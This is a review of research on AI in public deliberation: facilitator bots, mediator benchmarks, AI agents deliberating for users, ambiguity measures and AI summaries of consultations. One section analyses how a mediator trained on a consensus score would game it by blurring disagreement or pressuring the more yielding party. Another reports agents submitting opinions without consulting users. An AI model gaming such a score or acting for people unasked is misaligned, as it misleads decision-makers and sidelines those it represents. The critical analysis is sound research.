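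Vuk and colleagues tested a bot that adds arguments to a group discussion. They surveyed 66 European experts to compile a list of arguments about using AI in healthcare, then ran two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five chatted in writing for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the conversation with the list, randomly picked an argument that hadn't come up and introduced it with "Have you considered...?"

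In the first experiment, groups with the bot mentioned 16.2 different arguments on average, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, the average was 15.4 without the bot and between 16.2 and 17.4 with it, depending on how the researchers labelled it. Telling people that the bot was an AI made no significant difference. The researchers counted an argument if participants either raised it or responded to it, so some of the increase may be people answering the bot. The gain of one or two arguments is smaller than the three the bot could introduce.

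The bot didn't make participation more equal. In the second experiment, people also felt that the discussion represented their views and those of other groups less well. The drop was about 0.19 standard deviations when the bot appeared as a moderator. Hearing the missing arguments may have made people notice who was absent, or they may have resented the interruptions. An organiser who chose moderators by participant satisfaction might reject this bot for raising those arguments.

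Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. They asked groups of three to discuss how to divide money among three charities. Each group did this three times, with five minutes of written discussion each time, and the decisions helped determine how the researchers donated $7,200. The first study, with 204 people, compared three AI models as facilitators. The second, with 675 people, compared a facilitator that summarised, one that asked questions when it detected problems such as hasty agreement, and no facilitator.

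| Average per discussion, second study | No facilitator | Summarising | Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the three participants | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three participants | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality in the number of messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

Neither facilitator significantly increased consensus. There was little room for improvement, because the median group already scored 91 out of 100 for consensus after its first discussion. The researchers had also told participants that groups in closer agreement would have more say over the donations. The result is therefore weak evidence about deeply divided groups. Facilitated groups did do better in the trial where groups chose among candidates, but that trial measured how often they found the right answer, not how much they agreed.

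Most participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the counts in the table show that participation was about as unequal as before. People may have felt included because the facilitator acknowledged what they said, which has some value. In the first study they also preferred the two models that talked the most. One of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote about 540 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote 116.

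The facilitators also affected where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators made unusual proposals more prominent by repeating them, so that one person's suggested split became everyone else's starting point. This analysis was exploratory, and the explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment. If it is right, quotability mattered within the conversation itself, because a simple number is easier to restate than the reasons behind it. A consensus score would not capture this effect, since groups can agree just as closely on a different split.

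To isolate what AI contributes, researchers need a comparison group that does the same activity without AI. Revel's trial of reflection before a discussion had such a group, which reflected without a chatbot.

### ProMediate and SoCRATES: testing mediators on simulated disputes

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers test AI mediators on disputes between other AI models. In *PROMEDIATE*, Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) adapted six exercises from Harvard Law School's negotiation training. In one, a drug company and a health insurer negotiate a contract. Language models play the parties, each with its own preferences, and the mediator decides when to speak and what to say.

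After each turn, another model estimates how far each pair of parties agrees on each topic. The estimate is the average of five ratings: shared goals, common understanding, agreement on terms, cooperative tone, and similar ways of making decisions. The main result is the change in this average between the first ten turns and the last ten. When the parties were competitive, the average rose by 10.65% with a mediator designed around theories of social cognition and by 7.01% with a generic one. When human annotators judged which of two passages showed more consensus, they agreed with the automatic score 91% of the time.

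Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, built a larger test from real public disputes in eight fields, including healthcare, law and international relations. They ran each dispute three times without a mediator and kept it only if it ended in deadlock every time. That left 40 disputes, which they varied by changing features such as the parties' temper, culture and negotiating style. A model rates agreement on each topic from 1 to 5, and the researchers convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and average them. They then calculate the consensus gain, the share of the remaining gap that the mediator closes:

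consensus gain = 100 × (score with mediator − score without) / (1 − score without)

Suppose the Station Road dispute has two topics, the lane's hours and deliveries. Without a mediator, both end with a rating of 2, which converts to 0.25. With a mediator, both end at 3, which converts to 0.5. The gain is 100 × (0.5 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 33. The best of the eight models tested, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged a gain of 34.4. Both proprietary models tested, including GPT-5.4-mini, were small versions, so the results don't show the best that current models can do.

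Results varied widely by type of dispute. Mediators closed 41% of the gap in commercial transactions but only 17% in disputes inside organisations. Responding quickly didn't help much. The two models that responded fastest to a fall in agreement, Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B, had two of the three lowest gains.

### What a mediator trained on consensus gain would learn

Yun and colleagues built SoCRATES to test AI mediators. If a developer also trained a mediator to raise its consensus gain score, it would learn some useful skills. In a dispute over a bus lane, for example, passengers might care mostly about the lane's hours and shopkeepers mostly about deliveries. A mediator that discovered this could suggest a trade, and would deserve a higher score for doing so.

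But suppose the disagreement is justified because the shopkeeper cannot move her eight o'clock delivery and the passengers need a clear lane at eight to get to work. The table shows how three mediators would score, starting from the same ratings of 2 and 2.

| What the mediator does | Final ratings (hours, deliveries) | Consensus gain |
|---|---|---|
| Helps each side to understand why the other cannot move | 2, 2 | 0 |
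| Gets both sides to accept that "deliveries will be handled flexibly" | 2, 4 | 33 |
| Shows that the sides had misunderstood each other and were further apart on deliveries than they thought | 2, 1 | −17 |

The second mediator would get the reward, although the first and third would give the council better information. The score also ignores who gives way, so the gain could reach 100 if the shopkeeper surrendered on both topics. A mediator trained on this score would learn to arrange trades where it could, and otherwise to blur the disagreement or pressure whoever was more likely to yield. SoCRATES limits the blurring somewhat by giving each topic a fixed set of options, which makes it easier to see whether anyone has changed position.

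Both benchmarks also treat a fall in agreement as a reason to intervene. In SoCRATES, after a fall of 0.1 or more, the mediator scores higher on timeliness the sooner it speaks. With two topics, a drop of one rating point on either is enough to count, even if a passenger changed her mind because of new evidence. A good mediator would sometimes stay quiet and let her explain.

The first mediator would do somewhat better on ProMediate's score, which includes common understanding. If that rating rose from 0.2 to 0.9 and the other four stayed the same, the average would rise by 0.14. But a more cooperative tone would also raise the average, whether or not anyone understood anything. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that mediation also involves fairness, trust and the parties' satisfaction, and say they chose consensus because it is easier to score consistently. Consensus is a reasonable measure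 when the parties need a contract, but in a public consultation the council can decide without the residents' agreement, and may learn more from knowing exactly why they disagree.

### Habermolt: when AI agents deliberate for people

Habermolt takes people out of the discussion almost entirely. On a schedule the user sets, an agent checks the open deliberations, joins those for which it judges its interview notes sufficient, and submits an opinion and a ranking without first asking the user. When an agent adds a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the other agents check in again. The leading statement can therefore depend partly on rankings that no user or agent chose.

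Low and colleagues found that opinions agents wrote on their own initiative were less varied than those that followed an interview on the specific topic. The average similarity between opinions within a deliberation was 0.745 without the interview and 0.649 with it, on a scale with a maximum of 1. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents working alone began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes about a user didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

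The researchers suspect that the agents' opinions reflected the models' own tendencies instead of the users' views. The comparison included only 33 opinions from interviews, and people willing to be interviewed may already have held more unusual opinions. Still, the users' views alone don't easily explain the identical openings. If the agents' opinions are alike because similar models wrote them, a statement can have broad support among the agents but not among the people they represent.

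When users do correct their agents, the correction usually updates the agent's notes and so affects future opinions, but it leaves similar opinions in other deliberations unchanged. The platform also has no way to distinguish fixing a mistake from a change of mind. If the shopkeeper's agent has opposed bus lanes in ten deliberations and she now accepts a timed lane, she has to find and revise all ten opinions herself.

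## Text analysis: whether widely supported statements are vaguer

Experiments like those on the Habermas Machine measure how many people endorse a statement, but not whether they agree about what it would require. Testing whether popular statements are vaguer requires a measure of ambiguity that does not depend on popularity. Dong and colleagues built one, called DELTA (Divergence Evaluation of Linguistic Text Ambiguity), and applied it to statements from Polis and the Habermas Machine. Their analysis is the most direct test so far of whether agreement scores favour empty statements.

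### Measuring ambiguity through cases

A policy can sound exact and still be ambiguous. For example, people can disagree about whether buying carbon offsets counts towards "Net zero by 2050". DELTA therefore tests a policy on particular cases. Each rater reads the policy and a case, then answers whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. The verdict is 1 if the rater thinks the policy clearly permits the case, 0 if the rater thinks it clearly prohibits the case, and 0.5 if the rater answers "no" to both questions, because the rater cannot tell what the policy implies.

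The average verdict on a case is x, and the ambiguity score for that case is:

4 × x × (1 − x)

If every rater says the policy permits the case, the average verdict x is 1 and the score is 0. An average of 0.8 gives 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64, and an average of 0.5 gives the maximum score, 1. The formula doubles the chance that two raters picked at random would reach conflicting verdicts, which is 2x(1 − x), so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. A policy's DELTA score is the average of its scores on all the cases.

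Here are two of the Station Road statements with invented verdicts on three cases.

| Case | Timed lane: average verdict | Timed lane: score | Slogan: average verdict | Slogan: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A van unloads in the lane at half past nine | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A van unloads there at eleven | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| A taxi uses the lane at eight | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **DELTA score** | | **0.33** | | **0.88** |

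The timed-lane statement does badly on the last case because it doesn't mention taxis. The case would score 1 if every rater was unsure, and also if half were certain that taxis may use the lane and half that they may not. Dong and colleagues count both situations as ambiguity, although their formula can be used to report them separately. The difference should matter to a council, because uncertainty calls for an extra sentence about taxis, while a split between confident readers is a sign of a coming dispute.

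The choice of cases also affects the score. If all three had been about taxis, the timed lane would have scored 1. DELTA scores are therefore comparable only between statements that the same kind of raters tested on the same cases.

### How well simulated raters match people

Testing the 515 usable statements in the study's largest Polis dataset this way took more than 1.2 million answers, because 30 raters had to answer two questions for each statement in each of 40 cases. Dong and colleagues therefore used language models. GPT-5 read pairs of statements and invented scenarios that would comply with one and violate the other. It also made up 30 stakeholders to act as raters, in pairs with opposing interests. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answered as each stakeholder. The researchers switched off its reasoning because reasoning tends to make simulated people answer alike.

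To check this method against people, they wrote 20 university speech policies, ranging from a ban on true threats to "The university affirms its commitment to truth", and took 20 cases from real campus controversies. Thirty Americans, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, rated each policy. The simulated raters' ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

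That is a moderate match, but with a sample of only 20 policies, a standard calculation gives a wide plausible range of roughly 0.05 to 0.76. The researchers made this comparison only for campus speech, so nobody knows how well the simulated raters match people on Polis or Habermas Machine statements.

The alternative methods did worse. Scores from a dictionary that rates about 40,000 English words from abstract to concrete had little relationship to the human ranking. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was gave only a weak match, and asking it to imagine how much people would disagree also did poorly.

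A further test used policies about Australia's head of state, including some that sounded vague but were easy to apply and others that sounded precise but would divide readers. DELTA correctly ranked the ten easy-to-apply policies as the least ambiguous, while direct ratings put the policies in nearly the opposite order. This is weaker evidence for DELTA than it seems, because the researchers designed the test to defeat direct ratings and specified in each simulated rater's description how it would interpret the disputed terms. Still, the test shows that a model's impression of vagueness can be badly wrong. Low and colleagues relied on similar impressions when they had language models judge how specific and useful Habermolt's statements were.

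### Ambiguity and votes on Polis

Dong and colleagues applied the simulated version to the Taiwanese conversation about ride-hailing and three Austrian conversations about climate policy. They compared each statement's ambiguity with its bridging score, defined as the lower of its agreement rates in the two opinion groups. They had predicted that ambiguous statements would score higher, because vague wording lets people put off arguing about details.

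| Conversation | Statements compared | Link between ambiguity and bridging |
|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing, Taiwan | 63 | None found |
| Consumption, Austria | 126 | None found |
| Housing, Austria | 91 | None that was stable |
| Energy, Austria | 133 | Negative, but weak |

The table covers statements on which at least 20% of each opinion group responded. The researchers repeated the analysis with many other cutoffs and found no stable positive link between ambiguity and wide support in any conversation. In the energy conversation, more ambiguous statements tended to be less widely supported at every cutoff, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.30 where the result was statistically clear. The researchers treat this as suggestive because it appeared in only one of the four conversations.

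The result is more credible because it contradicts what the researchers expected. However, a noisy measure makes real correlations look weaker. If the simulated ranking has a correlation of 0.48 with true ambiguity, a true correlation of 0.5 between ambiguity and bridging would appear as about 0.24, and a true correlation of 0.2 as about 0.1. With four conversations of this size, the researchers would very probably have detected the larger correlation at least once, but they could easily have missed the smaller one. So vague statements probably have no large advantage on Polis, but they could have a small one.

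How passes are counted could also affect the result, because Polis treats them as votes and Dong and colleagues left them out. If a quarter of the passengers who like the Station Road slogan press "pass" instead of "agree", its support falls from 92% to 69% by Polis's count. With passes left out, it falls only to about 90%, provided that the other 8% vote against it. Polis's own score may therefore be lower for vague statements than this analysis suggests. It could also be lower for technical ones, if people pass on what they don't understand.

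The simulated cases may have made some clear statements look ambiguous. GPT-5 invented the cases from 30 statements in each conversation, chosen with a preference for longer statements. A short, precise demand for liability insurance might not address most of those cases, and DELTA counts that as ambiguity.

GPT-5 also translated the statements from Chinese and German, so the simulated raters judged different texts from the ones people voted on. A translator often has to choose one meaning of an unclear phrase, which can remove ambiguity that voters saw. The researchers did not control for length either. A longer statement can answer more questions but also gives people more to object to.

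The subject of a statement may matter more than its wording. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) examined Community Notes, which X also selects with a bridging score. X published about 27% of notes on scams and fraud, compared with 13% of notes on Ukraine and Russia. The words most typical of notes with cross-party support included "scam", "giveaway" and "airdrop", which are specific. Community Notes correct or explain posts instead of proposing policies, so these percentages don't apply to Polis. But the results suggest that a bridging score can favour subjects that are easy to agree on without favouring vague wording.

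On Mill Street, for example, such a score might fill the list with proposals like repainting the school crossing. Each would be clear and popular, and DELTA would detect no problem with them, but the council would still not know whether to close the street to cars.

### Ambiguity and the Habermas Machine's statements

Dong and colleagues also scored the ambiguity of 612 winning statements from the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly. In 203 discussions that began with group members on both sides, as ambiguity rose, fewer people said they "strongly agree" with the statement and more said they "slightly agree" or were neutral. The share who disagreed changed only modestly.

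This loss of enthusiasm does little harm to a statement in a yes-or-no vote, because slight agreement counts as much as strong agreement. Ranked ballots may give people more chance to reject vague statements, if someone has written a clearer alternative.

The analysis covers only winning statements. If the machine's selection process favoured vague drafts, many clear drafts would have lost before the researchers scored anything. The public data also contain around 2,000 losing statements that participants ranked. Comparing their ambiguity with the winners' would test much more directly whether vaguer statements tend to win, but no published study appears to have done so.

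The simulated raters are another weak point. GPT-5 was given the discussion questions but not told that the participants were British. One rater it invented for the question about prisons was a 67-year-old homeowner in Michigan who wanted any savings to appear on her property tax bill. She may not read a statement about British prisons as a British voter would. The study is also not fully independent, since Michiel Bakker helped develop both DELTA and the Habermas Machine. The researchers have, however, published their data and code.

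### What happens when people write for a score

Goodhart's law concerns what happens when people try to raise a score, but most people who submit a statement to Polis don't revise it repeatedly to do so. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, studied this kind of revision on a small scale with 44 university students in the United States. The students wrote policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should prefer domestic job applicants, then revised them to win more support from simulated versions of 90 people whom an AI had interviewed. The students whose proposals won the most support earned a $50 bonus.

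Some students could listen to the interviewees explain their views, while others saw only how predicted support was distributed. Both groups started near 50% support and ended at about 70–75%. But the students who heard the interviews acknowledged opposing views more often, averaging 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for the others. An organiser could not have seen this difference from the final support figures alone.

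One student without access to the interviews described adding "more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". This shows that people may try vagueness when they are writing for a score, but not that vagueness raises the score. On a scale from 0 (no clear stance) to 3 (several connected details), the two groups' statements were about equally specific, averaging 1.57 without the interviews and 1.68 with them. The support was also simulated by a model. Its predictions had matched 82% of the interviewees' original positions, but nobody asked the interviewees about the students' revised policies.

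When a model writes the statements, designers can tell it to be specific. Boehmer and colleagues ask their drafting model for a single clear stance and a "VERY HIGH" level of detail. They also set a minimum length of ten words for one dataset and eight for another. The length rule does little to stop platitudes, since the nine-word Station Road slogan would pass the eight-word minimum. The instruction to be specific probably helps more. In the Habermolt tests, the models acting as judges rated statements much more useful to a policymaker when the drafting model had been given such an instruction.

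### A description game with AI agents

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* that groups with many AI agents agreed on less concrete wording. They had 24 players describe the same abstract shape, made from geometric pieces, over 40 rounds. The share of players that were AI agents ranged from zero to three quarters. In each round, software paired the players at random, and each player wrote one sentence and then saw their partner's. Players earned more when the two sentences were more similar.

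Groups agreed strongly when 12.5% or 75% of the players were agents, and less strongly in between. The final descriptions were less concrete with 75% agents, averaging 2.72 on a five-point scale of word concreteness, compared with 2.99 with 12.5% agents. Typical words were "rabbit" and "sit" with 12.5% agents, and "triangle" and "asymmetrical" with 75%. People also reported less agreement with their group's final description when most of the players were agents.

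The drop in concreteness is weak evidence about political statements. Chen and colleagues measured it with the same word dictionary that barely tracked human disagreement in the DELTA study. "Triangle" may score as more abstract than "rabbit", but it can describe a geometric shape more precisely. The players also had no stake in the outcome, whereas a shopkeeper will notice if a statement about Station Road leaves out deliveries. Each condition had only one group, and the one with 75% agents included six people, so the result may partly reflect who happened to take part.

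The agents started with similar descriptions because they ran on the same model, and they changed their wording less than people did. Once agents made up a third of the group, people moved towards the agents' language more than the agents moved towards theirs. Something similar could happen in a deliberation where agents write many of the opinions. The identical openings on Habermolt suggest that agreement among agents could partly reflect a shared writing habit.

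### What makes a phrase get repeated

A slogan can be clear, so a measure of ambiguity cannot show whether agreement scores favour quotable statements. In *You had me at hello*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues (2012) studied the wording of quotable lines directly by comparing about 2,200 pairs of film lines. Each pair matched a line that users of the film site IMDb had listed as memorable with a line of the same length that the same character spoke nearby in the script. This design helps to separate the effect of wording from that of character and scene.

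The memorable lines used rarer words in about 60% of pairs, but their sentence patterns were ordinary. They also contained fewer pronouns such as "he" and "them", and fewer past-tense verbs. Such lines are easier to use elsewhere because a listener doesn't need to know who "he" is or what happened earlier.

*You are no Jack Kennedy* (Tan, Peng and Smith, 2018) used a similar design for US presidential debates. It compared about 14,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair had one sentence that newspapers quoted often and another of similar length that the same speaker said at almost the same point in the debate. The quoted sentences had more negative words, more contrasts made with words such as "not" and "but", and fewer uses of "we".

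In the Democratic primary debates for the 2016 election, for example, Bernie Sanders attacked the "casino capitalist process," and newspapers quoted the line 23 times within a week. They did not quote his nearby call for every family to get "a fair shake," although three out of five people in the experiment guessed that it was the more quoted line.

MacLaughlin and Smith looked for similar patterns in scripture and literature. The table compares some features that these studies found in lines that people repeat.

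| Feature | Film lines | Presidential debates | Scripture and literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" and "an", a sign of general wording | More | More | More in English works |
| Unusual words | More | Fewer; closer to newspaper language | Not reported |
| Superlatives, such as "best" | Not reported | No difference | More in four of five datasets |
| "We" | Not reported | Less | Not reported separately |

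General wording is the most consistent feature. MacLaughlin and Smith also found that often-quoted English passages more often contained abstract nouns and words such as "all", "always" and "nobody". The Station Road slogan, with its promise to work for "everyone", fits this pattern. But general wording can still be clear, as in the line "No cars on Mill Street".

The debate findings also suggest that agreement and quotability don't always go together. The Habermas Machine's statements typically use "We believe" and are meant to accommodate both sides, whereas newspapers preferred to quote negative, contrasting sentences with fewer uses of "we". If journalists treated residents' statements the same way, they would be more likely to quote the demand for a permanent bus lane than the slogan that everyone accepts. They may not, because a presidential debate is a contest and reporters covering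 it are looking for attacks.

Wording is also only a modest guide to what people will quote. In the debate study, software picked the quoted sentence from each pair 66% of the time and people did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. What gets quoted also varies by audience. MacLaughlin and Smith found that American newspapers tended to quote shorter Bible verses and academic journals longer ones. Within a book of the Bible, the two sets of quotation counts had an average correlation of only 0.40. A statement that a councillor likes to repeat may therefore not interest a reporter.

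### A study of quotability in deliberation

No published study appears to have measured the quotability of statements from citizens' assemblies, Polis or the Habermas Machine. The nearest work looks at press coverage of a whole process. The Scottish Government's research report *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland* measured the amount and tone of the assembly's coverage and found that months with more coverage tended to have more positive coverage. This helps explain the assembly's public image, but not which of its sentences people repeated or whether those sentences had won the most votes.

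Researchers could start with completed processes that have published both their statements and their votes:

1. Collect all the statements, including those that scored badly, and record how each opinion group voted and how many people passed.
2. Search newspapers, council minutes and social media for quotations over the following year.
3. Pair each often-quoted statement with a rarely quoted one of similar length on the same subject from the same process.
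4. Ask people from the area to judge what both statements would permit in particular cases, and calculate their ambiguity.
5. Test whether the often-quoted statements won more support across groups, and whether they were more ambiguous.

This analysis would show whether quotability, agreement and ambiguity occur together, but not whether one causes another. Organisers often put the highest-scoring statements at the top of a press release, so journalists may quote them because they are prominent. To account for this, researchers would need to record where each statement appeared, or persuade organisers to put equally popular statements in random order.

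An experiment could test whether catchy wording wins votes. Researchers would write four versions of a proposal and show each participant one at random.

| | Settles whether a van may unload at half past nine | Leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | "Reserve the lane for buses until ten, and allow deliveries after that." | "Reserve the lane for buses at suitable times, and allow deliveries at others." |
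| **Catchy** | "Buses till ten, boxes after." | "Room for buses, room for business." |

Other participants would first need to confirm that the catchy versions are easier to remember and that the versions in each column are about equally clear. If about 70% of people support a typical version, roughly 2,500 participants would give a good chance of detecting a five-point effect of either catchiness or vagueness. The researchers should repeat the experiment on several issues, because one clever rhyme or an unpopular bus lane could distort the result.

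If the catchy versions won more votes whether or not they settled the delivery question, agreement scores would favour quotability even when a statement was clear. If they won more only when they left that question open, the danger would come from combining catchy wording with a missing decision. Comparing the plain versions would show whether vagueness wins votes without catchy wording.

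## Tests of AI summaries: whose views survive

Officials who run a written consultation read a summary of the responses, whereas a Polis organiser would read the winning statements. If the summary leaves out an argument, that argument may have no effect on the decision, however clear it was. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that AI tools processed responses from more than 100,000 people for the UK government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. No official could read that many, so officials relied almost entirely on what the software kept.

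### How a model summarises thousands of comments

Small and colleagues tried out the main steps in their 2023 study, using Anthropic's model Claude on the comments from a Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. About 2,000 residents took part, though most people in a Polis conversation only vote. Systems differ, but most combine some of these steps:

1. The model reads the comments in batches, lists the topics in each batch and merges the lists.
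2. It sorts each comment under one or more topics.
3. It summarises each topic or opinion group, sometimes with the vote counts in view.
4. If there is still too much text, it summarises recursively. It summarises one batch, rewrites that summary to take in the next batch, and carries on to the end.

Analysts may also filter the comments first, for example by removing those on which many people pressed "pass".

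The researchers split the comments into batches because the first version of Claude they used could read only about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time. It reported that one group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis". A mayor could not tell from this whether the group denied the crisis or disliked the proposed remedies. A later version, which read all the comments at once, explained more clearly that this group wanted to treat addiction as a health issue, while the other preferred harsher sentences. The researchers judged the second method far superior, though they compared only a few outputs and did not score them. Current models can read much more text, so they need batches less often.

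The researchers also asked Claude to write consensus statements from the first, shorter summary. One ended, "Our differences make us stronger together." The researchers had not used an agreement score to select this line. The summary had already lost most of the detail, so the model had little except goodwill to write about. The researchers thought the statements sounded like typical consensus statements from real conversations, but did not put them to a vote.

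### Six comments out of 200

Suppose 200 people comment on the Station Road bus lane, and six of them point out that the road passes under an arched railway bridge. Double-decker buses fit only under the middle of the arch, so in a kerbside lane they would hit the side of it. If the six are right, the council cannot build the lane as planned, whatever the other 194 think.

Six of the 200 comments mention the bridge. A model reads the comments in eight batches of 25 and lists a topic only if at least three comments in a batch mention it. If the comments are in random order, the chance that at least one batch will contain three or more of the six is only about 21%. Otherwise, the model doesn't list the bridge, even though six mentions would have been enough if it had read all 200 comments together.

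The model then sorts the six comments under "road safety", with 34 others about speeding and crossings. Its summary of the topic is "Some residents raised safety concerns", which is true but useless to the engineer. Recursive summarising adds another risk, because a point from the first batch has to survive seven rewrites. If each rewrite has a 90% chance of keeping a minor point, the point has about a 48% chance of surviving all seven. On a voting platform, a filter might have removed the six comments at the start, since most residents don't know the height of the arch and would press "pass".

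According to *When Models Disagree* (2026), evaluators usually check whether a model has correctly identified each commenter's stance. That test would not detect the loss here, because all six commenters oppose the lane and the model correctly identified that. The paper proposes testing "representational validity" instead, meaning whether the model preserves the variety of arguments. It develops the idea using 1,260 comments on a US proposal about which foods shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits.

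### How well summaries represent minorities

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries on a larger scale, using a dataset called DeliberationBank. The researchers asked US residents ten questions on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees, and collected 300 written opinions on each question. Five language models turned sets of these opinions into 750 summaries.

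Another 4,500 people judged the results, six for each summary. Each person first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. None of them had written the opinions being summarized, so their ratings measure how well a summary represents other people with a similar range of views, not whether it kept a contributor's own point.

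The researchers then checked whether AI judges could replace human raters. They gave general-purpose models the same opinions and summaries, and no model's ratings correlated with the human ratings above 0.4. A smaller model that the researchers trained on the human ratings reached about 0.48. Each person rated from the standpoint of their own opinion, and nobody repeated their task, so it is unclear how closely even a second person's ratings would have matched theirs.

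The trained judge did much worse on two questions outside its training, about phones in schools and flexible work, where its correlations with human judgments fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. Almost every council consultation is on a new subject, so a judge that worked well on tipping may be no help with Station Road.

The researchers used the trained judge to score summaries from 18 models. Average scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the choice of model made only a modest difference. The researchers then looked at minorities in two ways, using 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives.

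First, the researchers asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Summaries represented those who answered "yes" less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. One point on the original five-point scale equals 0.125 after the researchers' conversion, so the largest gap is about two thirds of a point. Second, they used software to pick out opinions with unusual content. Across all ten original questions, these opinions scored 0.036 lower than the others on average, while randomly chosen groups differed by 0.001.

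The gap is consistent but small. One reason to be careful with it is that the trained judge measured it, not people. If the judge tends to give unusual opinions low scores whatever the summary contains, that would produce the same gap, and the random groups would not reveal the problem. Another reason is that unusual opinions are not always important. The software picked out one from somebody who uses AI to help brew kombucha, which a good summary of how AI has changed American life could leave out. The two methods identified mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap.

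An average score can also hide a serious omission. Suppose a summary of the Station Road comments leaves out the bridge and scores 0.70 for 194 people and 0.30 for the six, for an average of 0.688. A second summary includes the bridge but has less room for everyone else's points, so it scores 0.80 for the six and 0.68 for the others, for an average of 0.684. The second summary ranks lower, although it is the only one that would stop the council from building an unusable lane.

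Although the study's introduction lists "order bias" among its findings, its test of two models on up to 1,000 comments at a time found no consistent advantage for comments near the beginning or end. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) nevertheless cites the study as evidence that order matters. The test did not cover systems that process comments in batches, where order determines which comments the model reads together.

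### Which questions reach the experts

Organisers also have to compress people's contributions when they choose questions for an expert panel. In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) audited this choice at 12 panels in three deliberative polls on US electoral reform, AI chatbots and AI agents. Each panel had room for 7 to 11 of the 48 to 293 questions submitted.

Their measure builds on justified representation, the rule that every large enough group with a shared preference should get some representation. If experts can answer 8 questions out of 56, a group of seven is large enough to deserve one of the answers. The researchers had no record of which questions people most wanted answered, so they treated each submitted question as a voter who prefers similar questions, and used software to measure the similarity.

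The chosen set fails if seven or more voters are all closer to one omitted question than any of them is to any chosen question. The score is the size of the largest such group divided by seven. Lower scores are better, and any score below 1 passes. The table gives averages across the 12 panels, calculated from the published results.

| Method | Average score | Panels passed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.25 | 0 |
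| Human moderator | 1.10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o writes new questions, typical attempt | 0.82 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 attempts | 0.44 | 12 |
| Software picks from participants' own questions | 0.37 | 12 |

A typical set of questions from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored better than the moderator's at 10 of the 12 panels, though the difference was tiny at two of them. The moderators did worst at a panel on chatbots, where about 60 of the 293 voters had a closer match among the omitted questions, and a group of 27 would have been enough to deserve a place in the set. Choosing questions at random would have done better at that panel on average.

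Software that chose among participants' own questions had the best average score, so better representation does not require a model to rewrite anyone's words. The comparison favors this software, because it searches for the set of questions that scores best on the same test used to grade it. De and colleagues repeated the grading with other similarity models, and the software's choices still passed, but all of these models compare questions by their text.

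For a panel on electoral reform, the software chose the question "How can we change the system to benefit all Americans in their voting right?" This resembles many other questions, but an expert could hardly answer it usefully. The moderator's set had a score twice as high, yet it included a question about how three members elected from one district would vote in Congress. Similarity may therefore favour general questions for the same reason that agreement can favour general statements.

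Small and colleagues also found that this kind of measure can score a statement and its opposite as almost identical. That would be a serious fault in judging a summary of opinions. It matters less for questions, because an expert who explains how a bus lane affects trade answers both those who fear it will hurt the shops and those who hope it will help them. The audit also gives no weight to people who submitted no question. Moderators may also have had good reasons for their choices, such as picking questions that the experts on the panel could answer.

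### What people leave out without AI

People also lose ideas when they write their own recommendations. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, recorded 19 MIT students over a three-day assembly on campus sustainability. The students wrote and merged the recommendations themselves. Only afterwards did the researchers use a language model to find every suggestion in the transcripts, and it found 488. The students turned these into 29 draft recommendations, and 16 won the 80% support they needed to pass.

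The researchers examined the 100 suggestions that were least similar to any recommendation. They judged that 13 were distinct, workable ideas that the assembly had missed, even though it was a small group with three days to talk. Most of the rest were general priorities, overlapped with existing recommendations or were not practical enough to become recommendations. The study cannot show why the assembly missed these ideas, and it relies on the researchers' own judgement of what was workable.

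The final list also left out reasons. On the second day the students backed a proposal that MIT should sell its investments in fossil fuels. An expert then told them these were only a tiny part of the university's funds, and seven students withdrew their support. Support fell below 80%, and the proposal disappeared from the list. At least one student still valued selling as a statement of principle but had come to think it impractical. An official who read only the list might conclude that the students opposed selling.

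These losses differ from that of the Station Road bridge objection, which nobody rejected because nobody who could act on it ever read it. The students dropped the fossil fuel proposal after hearing an argument against it. A fair comparison between people and AI would therefore have to count only the ideas that disappeared without discussion.

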